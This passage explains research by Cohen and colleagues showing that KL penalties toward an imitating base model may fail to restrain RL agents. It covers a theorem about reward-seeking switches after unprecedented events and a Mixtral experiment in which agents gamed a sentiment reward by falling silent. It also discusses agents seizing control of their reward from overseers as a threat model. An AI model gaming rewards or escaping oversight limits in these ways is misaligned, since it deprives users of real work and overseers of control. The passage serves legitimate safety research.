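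The imitator in the theorem is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It gives every computer program that might be generating the person's actions a starting weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, where *n* is the program's length in bits, then shifts weight towards programs that predict well. This method, Solomonoff induction, is a formal version of Occam's razor, and no real computer can run it exactly. The agent acts in one long episode without resets, and its total KL divergence from the imitator is bounded. Let *E* be an event that has not happened before.

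1. Take any program that might describe the person. Write a second program that behaves identically until *E* happens and then switches to a policy that seeks reward.
2. The second program needs only a few extra instructions, to recognise *E*, compute the reward and search for a good policy. If these take Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times that of the original program.
3. Until *E* happens, both programs predict exactly the same actions. No amount of data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
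4. Since every program has such a counterpart, the programs that switch hold at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the total weight. After *E*, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The log ratio between the two probabilities can therefore never exceed Δ bits, and neither can its average. In nats, with a constant slightly tighter than the one in the paper's statement,

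$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\big[K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\big]\ln 2$$

Here π is the reward-seeking policy, ξ is the imitator, and *K* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. *U* is now the agent's total reward over its life. The policy can achieve any average reward *v* below the best possible. The third term is the length of the shortest program that computes the product of *v* and the probability that the imitator gives to the history *h* so far. The search needs this product as a target. The constant *d* covers a few general instructions.

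The KL depends only on the share of the mixture that already behaves this way, just as it does when a base model is changed to always write as one kind of writer. Here the mixture consists of programs, and any simple program has a share. After the agent takes a few reward-seeking actions, the imitator predicts that the person will keep acting this way, so further actions of the same kind add almost nothing to the KL.

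If all the terms came to 300 bits, for example, the switch would add at most 208 nats of divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, or about 0.00002 nats per token over ten million tokens. Until *E* happens, the agent can copy the imitator exactly and use none of its budget. The bound does not depend on how ethical the trusted people were.

Reaching nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous only if such rewards tend to come from bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the world and can secure the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of its reward away from the people in charge. A KL limit could prevent this only if it were smaller than the KL divergence required for switching to this behaviour.

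They also considered limiting total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, instead of KL. It performs worse because only reward-maximising actions become more likely under such a limit, even if the reference model perfectly copies the trusted person. A finite KL at least rules out actions to which the reference model gives zero probability.

### Why more examples hardly help

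The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only makes it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, which raises *K*(*E*). Similarly, events that are new to an adult take longer to describe than events that are new to a baby.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event that the agent has reached a particular time step, which is simple when the number of that step has a short description. Most large numbers take many digits to specify, but a few, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, have very short descriptions, and there is always another ahead.

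That number may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so we can conclude little about the next ten years from the proof alone. Ordinary events without precedent, such as a clock showing a new year for the first time, are a better reason for concern. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

### The teacher who stopped talking

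The researchers looked for the same mechanism in a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, a raw base model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. An RL agent wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

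The agent adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities, so Mixtral also served as its reference model. An ordinary KL penalty was difficult to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the agent chose how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed its adjusted probabilities with Mixtral's original ones to match that amount. The budget started at zero and rose during the first half of training. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

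The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's reply was usually empty too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came from the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. A limit of 10 nats was too tight for that change, and the agent only sometimes kept the conversation silent.

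GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the conversation by the first model in each pair.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total KL budget, which halved the KL per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so the lower KL per token did not make the agent more like the base model. A developer who watched only the per-token KL would have been misled, and Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking in terms of the total.

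They argue that the agents had moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. If a model always shows a behaviour and its KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats, the reference model must show that behaviour in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. It seems unlikely that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This is a plausible guess about the training data.

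The change went beyond style as defined here, because the agent stopped teaching when it went silent. It's less clear that the agent acquired a goal, since it found one route to reward and nobody blocked that route to see whether it would find another. The experiment also leaves an important step of the theory untested. Silence is a simple policy in itself, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity didn't come from maximising the reward. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The experiment does show that a real base model can give a simple, unhelpful policy enough probability that an RL agent can adopt it with 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base model, and then follow it with little further divergence.

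### How far the theorem applies to current models

The bound may not apply to a trained network, which isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor and may give a reward-seeking policy much less probability than 2<sup>−Δ</sup> after a new event. A base model also doesn't imitate one trusted person, since its corpus includes swindlers. Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as RL agents held close to a purely predictive base model, but the reference is usually an SFT model, and many developers have since dropped the penalty. An SFT model may give less weight to strange behaviour than a raw predictor does, but it also learned from examples, which can't cover every situation.

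The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists. Its proof finds the policy with an unlimited search over possible actions, whereas RL reinforces what the model has already tried. If *E* never happens during training, no reward can teach the agent what to do after it. The agent would have to work out that the new situation offers more reward and act on that without practice. This becomes more plausible as models get better at planning, but the Mixtral agent did not do it.

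How developers count the KL matters at least as much. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no memory of having switched, so it would have to use the KL needed for the switch again each time. The VibeThinker-3B run had an estimated drift of 1.4 nats per response, far too little for a switch that requires 208 nats. At the same rate of 0.0019 nats per token, an agent that works for weeks in one continuous context would accumulate 208 nats after about 110,000 tokens, and a limit on the average per token would allow it to use all of that at once. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to per-token limits on long-running agents than to tight limits on short replies.

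Running an imitator is much less risky than optimising on top of one. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. An imitator that gives a dangerous policy a probability of one in a billion will almost never follow it, whereas an RL agent benefits from seeking out that policy if the policy earns reward.

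### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model rather than the penalty. Their alternative keeps a set of the most plausible programs for the person's behaviour. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any program in the set gives:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\nu(a\mid h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, and a smaller α makes the set 𝓜<sub>α</sub> larger. When the programs disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

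In the coin example, suppose two programs remain plausible, one that never produces heads and one that produces heads 2% of the time. The minimum probability is 0 for heads and 0.98 for tails, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 2% of the time. A policy with a finite KL from this imitator can never produce heads. More generally, if the true description of the person is in the set of plausible programs, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The KL from the imitator is then at least as large as the KL from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

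The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which proves that events that would be unlikely if the person acted throughout also have a limited probability under the imitator. It also proves that the imitator's requests for help become rarer, because the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite. This still permits many requests. For example, a probability that falls slightly faster than one over the cube root of time would meet the condition and produce about 14,000 requests in the first million steps.

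The guarantee requires α to be smaller than the accepted risk of failure multiplied by the starting weight of the program that truly describes the person. That program would presumably be enormous, so its starting weight would be tiny and the set would have to include a vast number of alternatives. Nobody can compute such an imitator exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

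A LessWrong commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, saying that their method could produce performance somewhat beyond human level but not the best possible. Another commenter doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, since anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. The first commenter replied that rewards extend further, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led there.

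Another reply compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. It suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. For the silent teacher, nearly every token looked ordinary given the ones before it, but a one-line summary would have looked strange. The commenter hadn't tested this idea, which would require a model whose summaries reliably mention what went wrong.
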